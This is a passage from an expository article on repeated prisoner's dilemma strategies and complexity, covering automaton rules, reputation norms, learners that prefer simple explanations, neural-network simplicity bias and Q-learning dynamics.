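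A rule that keeps cooperating with its copy must stay in c after the opponent cooperates, and a rule that reacts to defection must leave c after the opponent defects. Only the two transitions from d are free, so there are four such rules. Three of them are grim, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. The fourth punishes for one round and then returns to c whatever the opponent does. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) calls it Forgiver.

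When only payoffs count, each of the four rules is in equilibrium with a copy of itself. Two copies each average 3, and a player who keeps defecting against any of the rules averages less.

| Rule | Most a player can average by defecting whenever it cooperates | Lowest δ that deters defection |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1 | ⅓ |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | ⅓ |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.5 | ½ |
| Forgiver | 2.5 | ½ |

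Linster found that eight of the 26 strategies are in equilibrium with a copy of themselves, including these four. The others are ALLD, another machine that cooperates once and then defects forever, and two machines that defect once and then cooperate. One of those two is Tat-for-Tit, and the other leaves its opening state whatever the opponent does. With long-run averages and a cost per state, ALLC can replace all six cooperative machines except Tat-for-Tit. So if nobody ever defects or makes a mistake, the cost rules out all four rules. If defections or mistakes keep their punishing states in use, the cost is the same for all four.

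Counting transitions as well only splits the group into two pairs. Grim and Forgiver need three transitions because they ignore the opponent's move while punishing, and the other two rules need four.

### After a single mistake

The four rules differ most when one player defects by accident. It also matters whether players move at the same time or take turns, each responding to the other's latest move.

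| Two copies of | Simultaneous moves | Average | Alternating moves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Both defect forever | 1 | Both defect forever | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | 2 | Both defect forever | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both soon cooperate again | 3 | Each cooperates on every third move | 1⅔ |
| Forgiver | They take turns defecting | 2 | Both soon cooperate again | 3 |

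With simultaneous moves, two win-stay, lose-shift players soon defect in the same round, and both then return to cooperation. If they take turns, one returns first. The other has just done well by defecting against a cooperator, so it defects again. Forgiver recovers cooperation only when players take turns, because both finish punishing before either sees a new defection. With simultaneous moves, one player is always punishing the other's last punishment.

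Zagorsky and colleagues let all 26 strategies compete in the alternating game under the replicator dynamics, with 5% of moves going wrong in games of 100 rounds. In one version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. This is the standard table with every payoff reduced by 1. From random starting mixtures, 77% of populations ended in a cooperative mixture that was about 83% Forgiver, 18% ended with only grim, and 5% ended with only ALLD. When cooperating raised the other player's payoff by only 2, grim was the most common outcome, at 52%.

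Other processes favour other rules. In *Learning Strategies*, Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002) simulated 1,000 players who start with no preference among the 26 strategies. Each player keeps a strategy for a while, scores it by its average payoff, and chooses again, favouring strategies with higher scores. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 8, 2 and 1, the four cooperative rules became much more common than the other strategies, and win-stay, lose-shift was the most common. The learning model has no complexity cost beyond the two-state limit, but Hanaki and colleagues chose its settings because they gave the best results across four games.

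In *Learning with Repeated-Game Strategies*, which uses a different learning model, grim is the most frequent strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. Grim was also the most common strategy in one of Linster's simulations, which started with equal shares of all 26 strategies and no cost for states. Before new mutants began to arrive, the population had settled at 57.5% grim, 16.4% win-stay lose-shift, 15.2% tit-for-tat and 10.5% Forgiver. Linster attributes grim's success to exploiting poor strategies. Grim earns more than tit-for-tat against 15 of the other 24 strategies and less against two.

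### When players cannot be sure what the other did

The results so far assume that both players see the moves actually made. Often, each player gets only a private, unreliable signal of the other's move, and neither knows what the other saw. Julian Romero reported in 2011 that when such players use two-state machines, win-stay, lose-shift is essentially the only way for them to cooperate.

To see why, suppose that players with the standard payoffs occasionally misread each other's moves, and consider the long-run averages as misreadings become very rare.

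| Rule | Against a copy | ALLC against the rule | ALLD against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 2⅓ | 3 | 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Even very rare misreadings have a large effect here, because a dispute lasts until another misreading ends it. For example, two Forgiver players start taking turns defecting after either of them misreads a move. Only the player who is cooperating can end the dispute by misreading, so disputes last twice as long as periods of cooperation. The players average a payoff of 2 for two thirds of the time and 3 for the rest.

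A player facing tit-for-tat or Forgiver therefore does better with ALLC, which never retaliates. But the best reply to ALLC is to defect, so neither tit-for-tat nor Forgiver can sustain an equilibrium. Two grim players are in equilibrium when only payoffs count, but they end up defecting forever. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation two rounds after a misreading, and their average payoff is about 2.94 if each misreads 1% of moves. ALLC does badly against win-stay, lose-shift because a player using that rule who starts defecting continues until they see a defection or misread a move.

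Misreadings also keep both states in use, so the rule survives a complexity cost of up to about half a point per state. The first move no longer affects the long-run average payoff, so Tat-for-Tit and win-stay, lose-shift are equally good.

This result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, as in Ioannou's simulations, ALLD would average 3 against win-stay, lose-shift while using one fewer state.

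It also requires machines that follow fixed transitions. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) describes a two-state machine that sustains cooperation under private signals by changing state at random. With the standard payoffs, a player could always cooperate after seeing cooperation and punish an apparent defection for one round with a probability of about one third. Defecting against this player gains 1 now but adds about a one-in-three chance of losing 3 in the next round, so the opponent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If both players use this strategy and misread 1% of moves, they average about 2.99 per round.

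However, because every strategy earns the same against this machine, even a tiny complexity cost would make ALLC or ALLD the better choice. In *Plausible Cooperation*, Compte and Postlewaite (2010) object that small changes in the payoffs or signals can destroy equilibria of this kind.

Compte and Postlewaite model players as having two mental states, normal and upset. Temperament and upbringing determine what makes a player upset, so the player chooses only whether to cooperate in each state. That leaves four plans, few enough to learn by experience. The main difficulty is getting both players back to normal at the same time. An occasional public signal can do this, and so can having one player lead and the other follow. Without either, good signals must do more to restore a player's mood than bad signals do to spoil it. Even when the model allows cooperation, constant defection is also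 an equilibrium, and Compte and Postlewaite do not try to explain which one players reach.

### Simple rules for judging reputations

People also cooperate with strangers based on reputation, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. A donor can give up some payoff to help a recipient, and an observer then labels the donor good or bad according to a shared norm. In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) measured how complex such norms are and how much cooperation each sustains.

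Each norm is written as a logical formula for when a donor gets a good reputation. The formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". A norm's complexity is the number of conditions in its shortest formula of this kind. The table shows four norms that use only the donor's action and the recipient's reputation.

| Norm | The donor becomes good by | Conditions | Matching rule in the repeated game |
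|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Helping anyone | 1 | Tit-for-tat |
| Simple standing | Helping anyone, or refusing someone bad | 2 | Forgiver |
| Shunning | Helping someone good | 2 | Grim |
| Stern judging | Helping someone good, or refusing someone bad | 4 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

The last column comes from replacing the donor's action with the opponent's last move and the recipient's reputation with one's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, cooperates if both players cooperated or both defected, which takes four conditions. Counting conditions makes tit-for-tat the simplest of the four rules and win-stay, lose-shift the most complex, but grim and Forgiver are still tied. Oprea's subjects, however, found grim the least costly of the three rules they tried, and tit-for-tat no less costly than win-stay, lose-shift.

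Santos and colleagues simulated populations of 50 in which helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 5. Each kind of error has a 1% chance. Players start with random strategies and tend to copy those who earn more. The norms can also depend on the donor's current reputation and the recipient's previous one, so there are 65,536 possible norms and 256 possible strategies. Only about 0.2% of the norms led players to help more than 90% of the time.

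Stern judging was the simplest norm to pass 90%, and more complex norms did no better. Simple standing worked well when players could not use the recipient's previous reputation, but not when they could. Unlike the successful norms, it gives a donor a good reputation for helping someone who has been bad for two rounds in a row.

The results were similar when each condition in a player's strategy reduced that player's payoff by 0.1. The norms that used the recipient's previous reputation then no longer sustained cooperation. A donor under stern judging can help people with a good reputation, which takes one condition.

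Simplicity alone would not select stern judging, because the simplest norm of all, under which everyone counts as good, does not sustain cooperation. Stern judging is the simplest only among the norms that do. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, had found that selection between groups favours it, and compared its simplicity to that of tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

Later work supports this ranking mainly when everyone agrees on each person's reputation. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) describes a broad consensus that stern judging does best among norms like those in the table. But it shows that a public institution of the right size and strictness can make any of these norms sustain at least as much cooperation.

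Private judgements pose a more serious challenge. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) discusses the "leading eight", a group of cooperative norms that includes stern judging and simple standing. When people rely on their own unreliable observations, populations using these norms can split into groups that rarely help each other. Stern judging is especially vulnerable, because two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Under simple standing, they disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses. Private information therefore weakens stern judging, although in the repeated game it favours the matching rule.

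### Conventions that are mirror images

Even a perfect measure of complexity could not select one outcome in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players choose where to spend an evening. In the version that Hanaki and colleagues use, each player gets 3 if they go to different places. If they go to the same place, the player who prefers it gets 18 and the other gets 6.

Always meeting at player 1's favourite place takes one state per player, and so does always meeting at player 2's. Swapping the players and the places turns one convention into the other without changing the number of states or transitions, so any measure based only on the machines' structure must rate them equally. Efficiency doesn't distinguish them either, because the total payoff is 24 in both cases, although each player strongly prefers the convention that uses their own favourite.

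Alternating between the two places gives each player an average of 12 and requires two states per player. A player who always went to their own favourite would average 10.5 with one state, so alternation is an equilibrium if each state costs less than 1.5. Alternation also has two versions, because either player's favourite can come first.

People find such conventions. In an experiment that Hanaki and colleagues describe, 24 pairs played this game for 50 rounds, and most averaged close to 12 each. Arifovic and Ledyard report that pairs often either settle quickly on one place or learn to alternate (*Learning to Alternate*, 2018).

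Having everyone adopt the same simple rule would not help here. If the rule tells players when to insist on their own favourite and when to give way, two copies always make the same choice, so they never coordinate, and their payoffs average 3. In the simulations by Hanaki and colleagues, learners in this game mostly used two rules that are mirror images of each other. One insists first, then gives way until the opponent insists. The other gives way first, then insists until the opponent gives way. When paired, the two rules alternate between the players' favourites from the first round.

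Reputation norms have the same ambiguity. Stern judging labels a donor bad for helping someone bad or refusing someone good, and good otherwise, so swapping the words "good" and "bad" leaves the rule unchanged. A population could therefore help only people labelled bad, and everyone would then be bad and receive help. This convention is exactly as simple as the usual one, but a newcomer who helped only good people would help nobody, earn a good reputation and receive no help.

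## Whether a learner that prefers simple explanations can learn a threat it never sees

A newcomer to any of these conventions has to work out the rule from other people's behaviour. Most of the models so far penalise players for running complex strategies. In the models below, a player who doesn't know the opponent's machine adopts the simplest explanation that fits past play. Such a player might find grim easy to run and still fail to recognise it in an opponent.

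### A hundred rounds of cooperation

Suppose two players have cooperated for a hundred rounds, and one of them tries to infer the other's machine. ALLC, grim, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver all fit this history, but ALLC is the simplest because it needs only one state, while the others need two. If the player infers ALLC, the best reply is to defect every round, with an expected payoff of 4 per round instead of 3. But if the opponent is playing grim, the first defection ends cooperation permanently.

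More rounds of cooperation don't help, because the learner could tell these five machines apart only by defecting. A learner that has seen only cooperation can't check whether leaving a threat out of its forecast would lead it into a mistake. Eliaz's players also prefer simple forecasts, but they can check this because they know the opponent's machine from the start.

### Choosing among equally simple explanations

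Maenner (2008), in *Adaptation and complexity in repeated games*, models this kind of learning in two steps. First, each player infers a minimally complex strategy for the opponent that fits observed play. Each player then adapts by choosing a minimally complex best response to that strategy. Play is in a steady state when neither step changes any player's inference or strategy.

Several explanations are often equally simple. Maenner finds that if players choose among these at random, and each has some chance of being chosen, every steady state is a Nash equilibrium in which players repeat equilibria of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that players always defect.

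Give and Take shows why so little survives. The two players take turns defecting, so the learner sees the opponent alternate between defecting and cooperating. The learner never sees what happens if it refuses to give, or if it cooperates when it could have taken. In each of these two cases the opponent's machine could move to either of its two states, so four two-state machines fit what the learner sees.

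| Opponent's move after a refusal to give | Opponent's move after unexpected cooperation | Inferred machine | Best reply | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | Give and Take | Keep alternating | 2 |
| D | C | Tit-for-tat, starting with D | Always cooperate | 3 |
| C | D | Fixed alternation | Always defect | 2.5 |
| C | C | Forgiver, starting with D | Cooperate whenever the opponent does | 3 |

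Sooner or later, a random choice lands on one of the last three machines, and the learner stops alternating.

Maenner also considers "cautious" inferences, which allow more steady states. These are self-confirming equilibria whose play could also occur in a Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player is right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. For example, two ALLC players might each cooperate because they believe that the other plays grim and would punish a defection, though neither would. Their experience never contradicts this belief, and ALLC is the smallest best reply to grim.

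To keep cooperating, such a player must assume that a deviation nobody has tried would be punished. In Give and Take, this assumption doesn't make the explanation more complex, because the machine that punishes a refusal has two states, like the others. After a hundred rounds of cooperation, the assumption does add complexity, because grim, which punishes deviation, needs one more state than ALLC. A learner who allows for grim at that point is choosing a more complex explanation because it is safer. If players use different inference rules, the set of steady states can lie between the random and the cautious cases.

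### Grouping rare events with common ones

Maenner's players look for explanations that fit what they have seen, while statistical learning methods usually accept some error in return for a simpler model. Spiegler's *Machine-Learning to Trust* (2025) studies whether cooperation can last when players rely on predictions from such methods.

Players move one after another in an endless line, and each sees only the previous player's move. A player loses θ by cooperating, where θ is between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the next player cooperates. In the standard table, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 when the other cooperates, so θ = ⅓.

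Cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the next player's chance of cooperating by at least θ. In an ordinary symmetric equilibrium with some cooperation, it raises that chance by exactly θ. If the increase were larger, everyone would cooperate even after a defection, and the threat would disappear. With θ = ⅓, cooperation can last forever if players always cooperate after cooperation and do so two thirds of the time after a defection.

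In Spiegler's model, an algorithm sorts situations into groups and predicts the average behaviour in each group. It chooses the groups that minimise

c × (number of groups) + (mean squared prediction error),

where each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Spiegler calls such a grouping ML-optimal. In an *ML equilibrium*, players respond optimally to the predictions from an ML-optimal grouping of their own population's behaviour. Constant defection always qualifies, because a single group predicts it perfectly.

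With only one value of θ, there are two situations to distinguish, one after cooperation and one after defection. Let q be the share of moves that are cooperative. Merging the two groups saves c and raises the prediction error by q(1 − q)θ², so the algorithm keeps them apart only if

q(1 − q)θ² ≥ c.

As q approaches 1, the left side approaches zero. The algorithm then merges the groups and predicts the same response to cooperation and defection, which removes any reason to cooperate. Because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, cooperation is impossible if c exceeds θ²/4. The table shows the limits when c = 0.01.

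| Cost of cooperating, θ | Highest possible share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|
| ½ | 96% |
| ⅓ (standard payoffs) | 90% |
| ¼ | 80% |
| ⅕ | 50% |
| Less than ⅕ | 0% |

At the standard payoffs, the most cooperative population cooperates 93% of the time after cooperation and 60% of the time after defection. If defections make up less than a tenth of all moves, the algorithm stops distinguishing the response to defection from the response to cooperation.

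Cooperation is harder to sustain when it requires only a small sacrifice. A small difference in the next player's response is then enough to motivate cooperation, but omitting it would add little to the prediction error, so the algorithm leaves it out. Mean squared error depends on how often a threat is carried out and how much it changes behaviour, not on how much a player would lose by overlooking the threat.

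### Learning a threat by analogy

Spiegler also lets θ take several values, which all players can see, and lets the algorithm group situations across them. This usually makes cooperation harder, because players need more distinctions. For almost all sets of values, players cannot cooperate at m values of θ if 2cm³ is greater than 1. With c = 0.01, this limits cooperation to at most three values, however many θ can take.

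But players who group situations can also learn about a threat that nobody carries out. This result uses a stricter form of the equilibrium, in which a situation that never occurs belongs to the group whose prediction is closest to what players would do in it. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, and c is again 0.01. The following behaviour is then an equilibrium.

| θ | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection | Share of cooperative moves |
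|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 20%, but no one defects | 100% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 33% |

The algorithm puts both responses to defection in one group. Players at θ = 0.8 never see a defection in the long run, but they expect the response that defections get at θ = 0.4, and this expectation is enough to deter them from defecting.

Spiegler proves that full cooperation is possible at no more than half the values of θ, because each such value must be paired with a different value at which defections still occur. For almost all sets of values, cooperation at the second value in each pair stays below 100% by some fixed margin, even as c approaches zero.

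In this example, players cooperate more when cooperation costs more. If the algorithm may only make predictions in which cooperation never rises with its cost, players cannot sustain cooperation at every value of θ when the highest value is close to 1.

### What the complexity penalty stands for

A learner with unlimited data would have no reason to avoid complex models. Spiegler therefore treats the penalty as a stand-in for errors from finite samples. In an earlier draft, Spiegler replaces the penalty with sampling noise that is greater for rarer situations, and derives the same inequality with a noise constant v in place of c.

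If the noise comes from observing N moves, v is at most 1/(4N). At the standard payoffs, the learner then needs only two or three defections in its sample, however large the sample is. The limit on cooperation therefore rises towards 100% as data accumulate, which makes the result much less discouraging for learners with long records. But a learner still learns nothing about the threat from a record with no defections.

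Spiegler warns that this exercise can't serve as a full foundation for the model. Predictions from a noisy sample would almost always make one action strictly better, but cooperation in this game requires players to be indifferent between actions. That requirement arises in a setting where each player remembers only one move. Two patient tit-for-tat players have a strict reason to cooperate, so small errors in their predictions would be less likely to disrupt cooperation.

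Spiegler and Waizmann (2026), in *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, study players whose algorithms choose models by how well they predict data not used to fit them. The algorithms can choose simple models even without a complexity penalty, because simple models often predict new data better. But the game is static, so it has no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

### Testing each threat once

Players could also produce the evidence themselves by testing the threat. Spiegler (2005), in *Testing threats in repeated games*, proposes an equilibrium in which players give up an immediate gain only after they have seen what happens when they take it. Spiegler's example is a leader who must justify a costly fight to the public. The leader first tries a softer policy, and its failure shows why fighting is necessary.

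For each state of the opponent's machine, the definition compares the action that is best for the current round with the one that is best in the long run. If they differ, the player must take the short-run action on first meeting that state and eventually settle on the long-run action. If they are the same, the player always takes that action. Players don't fully optimise under this rule, because testing the short-run action can lower their payoffs.

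Grim cannot sustain cooperation here, since the first test triggers permanent defection. Fixed-length punishments also fail if the machine then returns to the state where the deviation occurred. The two players' tests overlap, so one player has to cooperate while the other is punishing it. The punished player has no reason to cooperate, because the punishment lasts just as long whatever it does.

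Machines that respond to the other player's behaviour during a punishment can succeed. Spiegler gives an example of two three-state machines that produce this play with the standard payoffs.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 2 | D | C | 4, 0 |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 4 |
| 5 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 6 onwards | C | C | 3, 3 |

Player 1 tests player 2's willingness to punish in round 2, and player 2 does the same to player 1 in round 4. Each also tests whether the other will keep defecting until it sees cooperation. Each player earns 7 in the first five rounds, compared with 15 for immediate cooperation. With δ = 0.99, this lowers each player's average payoff by about 0.08. Spiegler proves that patient players in games like the prisoner's dilemma can't begin lasting cooperation before round 6.

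This opening is enough to teach the threats to a learner that prefers simple explanations. No machine with fewer than three states fits either player's moves. Every three-state machine that fits has only one cooperative state, and it leaves that state after a defection. Cooperation is the best reply to each of these machines. But the learner has to remember the opening. If it fits its model only to the last hundred rounds, ALLC eventually becomes the simplest explanation again.

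Spiegler finds that a folk theorem still holds for the prisoner's dilemma, so testing does little to narrow down the possible outcomes, but it does affect which kinds of punishment work. In chicken, if the payoff from mutual cooperation is high enough, two players who always answer a defection with a defection can't reach lasting cooperation. Their tests lead to mutual defection, which is not a one-shot equilibrium in that game, so each player needs a further test to justify it.

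### What experiments cost

Spiegler suggests that testing each threat once could also be a rule of thumb for players who are unsure about their opponent, because the best way to experiment is hard to calculate. The payoff a player loses by testing depends on which machine the opponent uses. Suppose that, after a long period of cooperation, a learner defects twice and then cooperates twice, but keeps defecting if the opponent doesn't react to the first defection.

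| Opponent | Opponent's next four moves | Learner's payoffs | Best average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C, C, C, C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift or Forgiver | C, D, C, C | 4, 1, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | C, D, D, C | 4, 1, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Grim | C, D, D, D | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The learner loses between 1 and 4 points in total by experimenting against the three forgiving rules, but 2 points in almost every later round by experimenting against grim. A very patient learner gains from the experiment if it considers ALLC more than twice as likely as grim. A learner that halves a machine's probability for each additional state is exactly at that threshold. A learner with a stronger preference for simplicity experiments and permanently loses the cooperation of any grim player it meets.

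One experimental defection is enough if the opponent's machine never changes and the learner remembers the result. A learner that uses Spiegler's penalised predictions has to repeat the experiment. Tit-for-tat responds completely differently to defection and cooperation, so against it the learner must defect in a share ε of rounds such that ε(1 − ε) ≥ c. With c = 0.01, that is about one round in a hundred. Each isolated defection loses the learner 2 points, because it gets 4 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so the average loss is about 0.02 points per round. Against a machine that punishes for twenty rounds, each defection loses 39 points, or about 0.39 per round if the learner defects once every hundred rounds. Both average losses are small compared with the 2 points per round that the learner gains from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

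Experiments with artificial agents also suggest that exploration can help. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that an agent that learned models of its opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did significantly better when it explored their behaviour. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) had the agent keep several possible models, each with a probability, and judge every action by its long-run payoff and by what it would reveal about the opponent. This did better than other exploration methods. An agent can weigh the risk of permanent punishment before it defects only if it still considers grim possible and has not settled on ALLC.

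Some threats are too complicated for a learner to explore. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes a machine that stops punishing only after the opponent plays a particular sequence of C's and D's. There are 1,024 possible ten-move sequences, and the expected time to learn the machine grows exponentially with its number of states. A preference for simplicity helps if the learner can assume that the opponent uses one of the simplest machines that support some pair of payoffs. There are then fewer than 24Q³ candidates with Q states, and the learner can identify the right one in a reasonable time.

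Mor and colleagues' definition of "support" makes an assumption about the opponent. A machine supports a pair of payoffs if any repeating pattern that gives its owner less also gives the other player less. ALLC does not support (3, 3), because an opponent who always defects lowers the owner's payoff to 0 and raises their own to 4. Grim and tit-for-tat do support it. After a hundred rounds of cooperation, a learner that looks for the simplest machine that supports (3, 3) would therefore infer a threat it has never seen.

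Someone who assumes that a long-standing business partner would retaliate if cheated reasons this way. Whether the assumption is sound depends on how the partner treats complexity. If the partner drops every unused state, as in Rubinstein's model, ALLC is the correct inference, and the learner is passing up a profitable defection for fear of a threat that no longer exists.

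## What neural networks and language models learn in repeated games

Training a neural network tends to produce simple explanations, even when nobody penalises complicated ones. This simplicity bias affects which strategy a network learns, whereas a penalty on states makes a player drop parts of a strategy it already has. Because of this difference, the theorems about machines don't automatically apply to networks that learn to play repeated games.

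### Where the bias comes from

A network turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks have more weights than examples, so an enormous number of functions would fit. Most would be useless on new cases, yet training usually produces one that works on them.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied untrained networks to explain why deep learning generalizes. They drew weights at random for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions. Instead, some functions came up repeatedly,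 and all of the common ones were simple.

A bound from information theory predicts this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) approximates the length of f's shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, adding ten bits to K(f) lowers the upper bound on P(f) about a thousandfold. The bound shows only that complicated functions cannot be common, so the experiment was needed to show that simple functions are common.

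In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether the bias makes trained networks work well. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both versions did badly when it was very complex.

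Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions are together more likely than simple ones unless the probability of each falls about as fast. In the strongly biased networks the two effects nearly cancel, so every level of complexity is about equally likely before training. The complexity of the function a network learns therefore depends on the training examples, rather than always being as low as possible.

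### What a random network would play

A strategy that depends only on the last round is a function with two yes-or-no inputs, one for each player's move. The smallest network that can play such a strategy is a single unit. It multiplies each move by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and cooperates if the total is positive. Suppose C counts as +1 and D as −1, and the constant and both weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Ignoring the first move, the probability of each strategy is then as follows:

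| Strategy | States | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1 | 10.8% |
| ALLC | 1 | 10.8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 10.8% |
| Grim | 2 | 4.4% |
| Forgiver | 2 | 4.4% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 0% |

The unit plays tit-for-tat when the weight on the opponent's move is positive and larger than the combined size of the other two numbers. It is equally likely to play ALLC, which happens when the constant is positive and larger than the combined size of the two weights. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates when the two players' last moves matched, which a network with an extra layer can detect but a weighted sum of the two moves cannot.

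The percentages would change with a different network or a different way of coding the moves, but they show that how simple a rule is for a network need not depend on its number of states. Tit-for-tat is as easy to reach here as ALLD, and the four cooperative two-state rules, which counting states cannot distinguish, have quite different chances of being reached.

### A bias, a weight penalty and a running cost

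Simplicity can enter a network's training in several ways, and they have different effects on threats.

The bias in training does not lower any player's payoff. If a network has learned to punish defection, its owner saves nothing by removing that ability, so the reason grim trigger fails in Rubinstein's model does not apply. The network could still lose the ability over a long period of training without defections, because training would no longer reinforce the response to defection. This loss would be closer to the drift in Volij's argument than to a player economising on states.

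A weight penalty, or weight decay, subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared weights from the network's score during training. Valle Pérez and colleagues treat it as separate from the built-in bias, since networks can generalise well without it. The penalty can remove an unused threat. In the single-unit example, suppose the constant counts as a weight and the total must be at least 1 after mutual cooperation, the only situation that two cooperating players meet. The smallest weights that achieve this are one third each. With those weights, the unit also cooperates after the opponent defects, so it no longer threatens to punish defection.

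If the players sometimes defect by accident, training covers all four situations. Suppose the total must have an absolute value of at least 1 in each situation, positive for C and negative for D. Tit-for-tat and ALLC then both need squared weights that sum to 1, so replacing one with the other does not reduce the penalty. For Grim and Forgiver, the sum is 3. The penalty therefore discourages unused threats in a perfectly cooperative relationship, but it ranks strategies differently from a count of states once every response is in use.

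The closest equivalent to the machine game is a running cost, where the designer could subtract a fixed amount from the payoff in every round for each memory unit the network contains. Even then, a few units can represent many states. Ten on-off memory units can distinguish 1,024 states, and 30 can distinguish just over a billion, enough for the enormous machines in Hernández and Solan's example. The network would need further units to update its memory, but a long count would reduce its payoff far less than it would reduce the payoff of a machine charged for each state.

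### Folk theorems for small networks

Economists noticed in the 1990s that small networks can carry out strategies that need many states. In *Perceptrons Play the Repeated Prisoners-Dilemma*, In-Koo Cho (1995) modelled players as perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. Each associative unit in a perceptron does a simple calculation on the inputs, and the output depends on a weighted sum of the results. Cho showed that perceptrons with a single associative unit are enough for a folk theorem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if mutual cooperation is efficient.

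In *Bounded rationality, neural network and folk theorem in repeated games with discounting*, Cho proved that networks with at most seven associative units are enough for Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the folk theorem, in which threats must be credible, in all two-player games with discounting. Each unit performs only an elementary operation, such as taking a maximum or checking a threshold.

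The fixed limit of seven units contrasts with Cooper's model, where the machine in the earlier example needed 300 states to hold average payoffs down to 1.02. Payoffs closer to 1 require even more states. If seven units are enough for every payoff, a small complexity cost per unit can't do much to favour one level of cooperation over another through size alone.

But Cho limits the strategies players can use and imposes no complexity cost. If each unit reduced a player's payoff, the player might still remove a unit needed only to carry out an unused threat, and the opponent could then defect. The folk theorem for perceptrons therefore corresponds to the one for finite machines without complexity costs, and it leaves open how such costs would affect the equilibria.

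*Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) studies games with a fixed number of rounds in which one player uses a perceptron and the other a finite automaton. Each device can carry out some strategies that the other cannot, so no simple rule converts the size of one into the size of the other. With suitable limits on both devices, cooperation in almost every round is an equilibrium outcome.

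### Learners that share a table

Most experiments on learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma use Q-learning, which in its basic form involves no neural network. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates, for each situation and action, the long-run payoff from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. After each round it moves the relevant estimate towards the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the new situation.

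A learner that remembers one round distinguishes four situations and chooses between two actions, so its table has eight entries for any strategy, whether ALLD or win-stay, lose-shift. Any preference among strategies must therefore come from the learning process and the limit on memory.

Only three strategies can last when a learner faces a copy of itself and exploration is rare: ALLD, grim, and win-stay, lose-shift. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) confirms this for games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by a fixed amount. Tit-for-tat fails because exploration teaches each learner the best action in every situation, and retaliating is not always best. After one player exploits the other, tit-for-tat has the exploited player retaliate just as its opponent returns to cooperating. A patient player does better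 to cooperate too, which restores steady cooperation, than to retaliate and start a series of alternating defections.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two players who share one table of value estimates can move from ALLD to win-stay, lose-shift. Their initial estimates for cooperation must be optimistic, but not too optimistic. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.6, and with estimates expressed as average payoffs per round, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 1 and 1.75, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 1.75 and 3.

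Without exploration, learning then goes through these steps:

1. Both players defect and earn 1 per round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1, until cooperating looks better.
2. Both cooperate and earn 3. The table still recommends defecting after mutual cooperation, so they defect in the next round and go on alternating between 3 and 1.
3. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 1.75, the discounted average from this alternation. Once cooperating looks better, they cooperate in every round.

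They now play win-stay, lose-shift, and their estimate for continued cooperation rises towards 3, so they have no reason to change again. The shared table is a large part of the reason they get there, because it makes both players try cooperation in the same round. Norman's separate learners had to wait for that to happen by chance.

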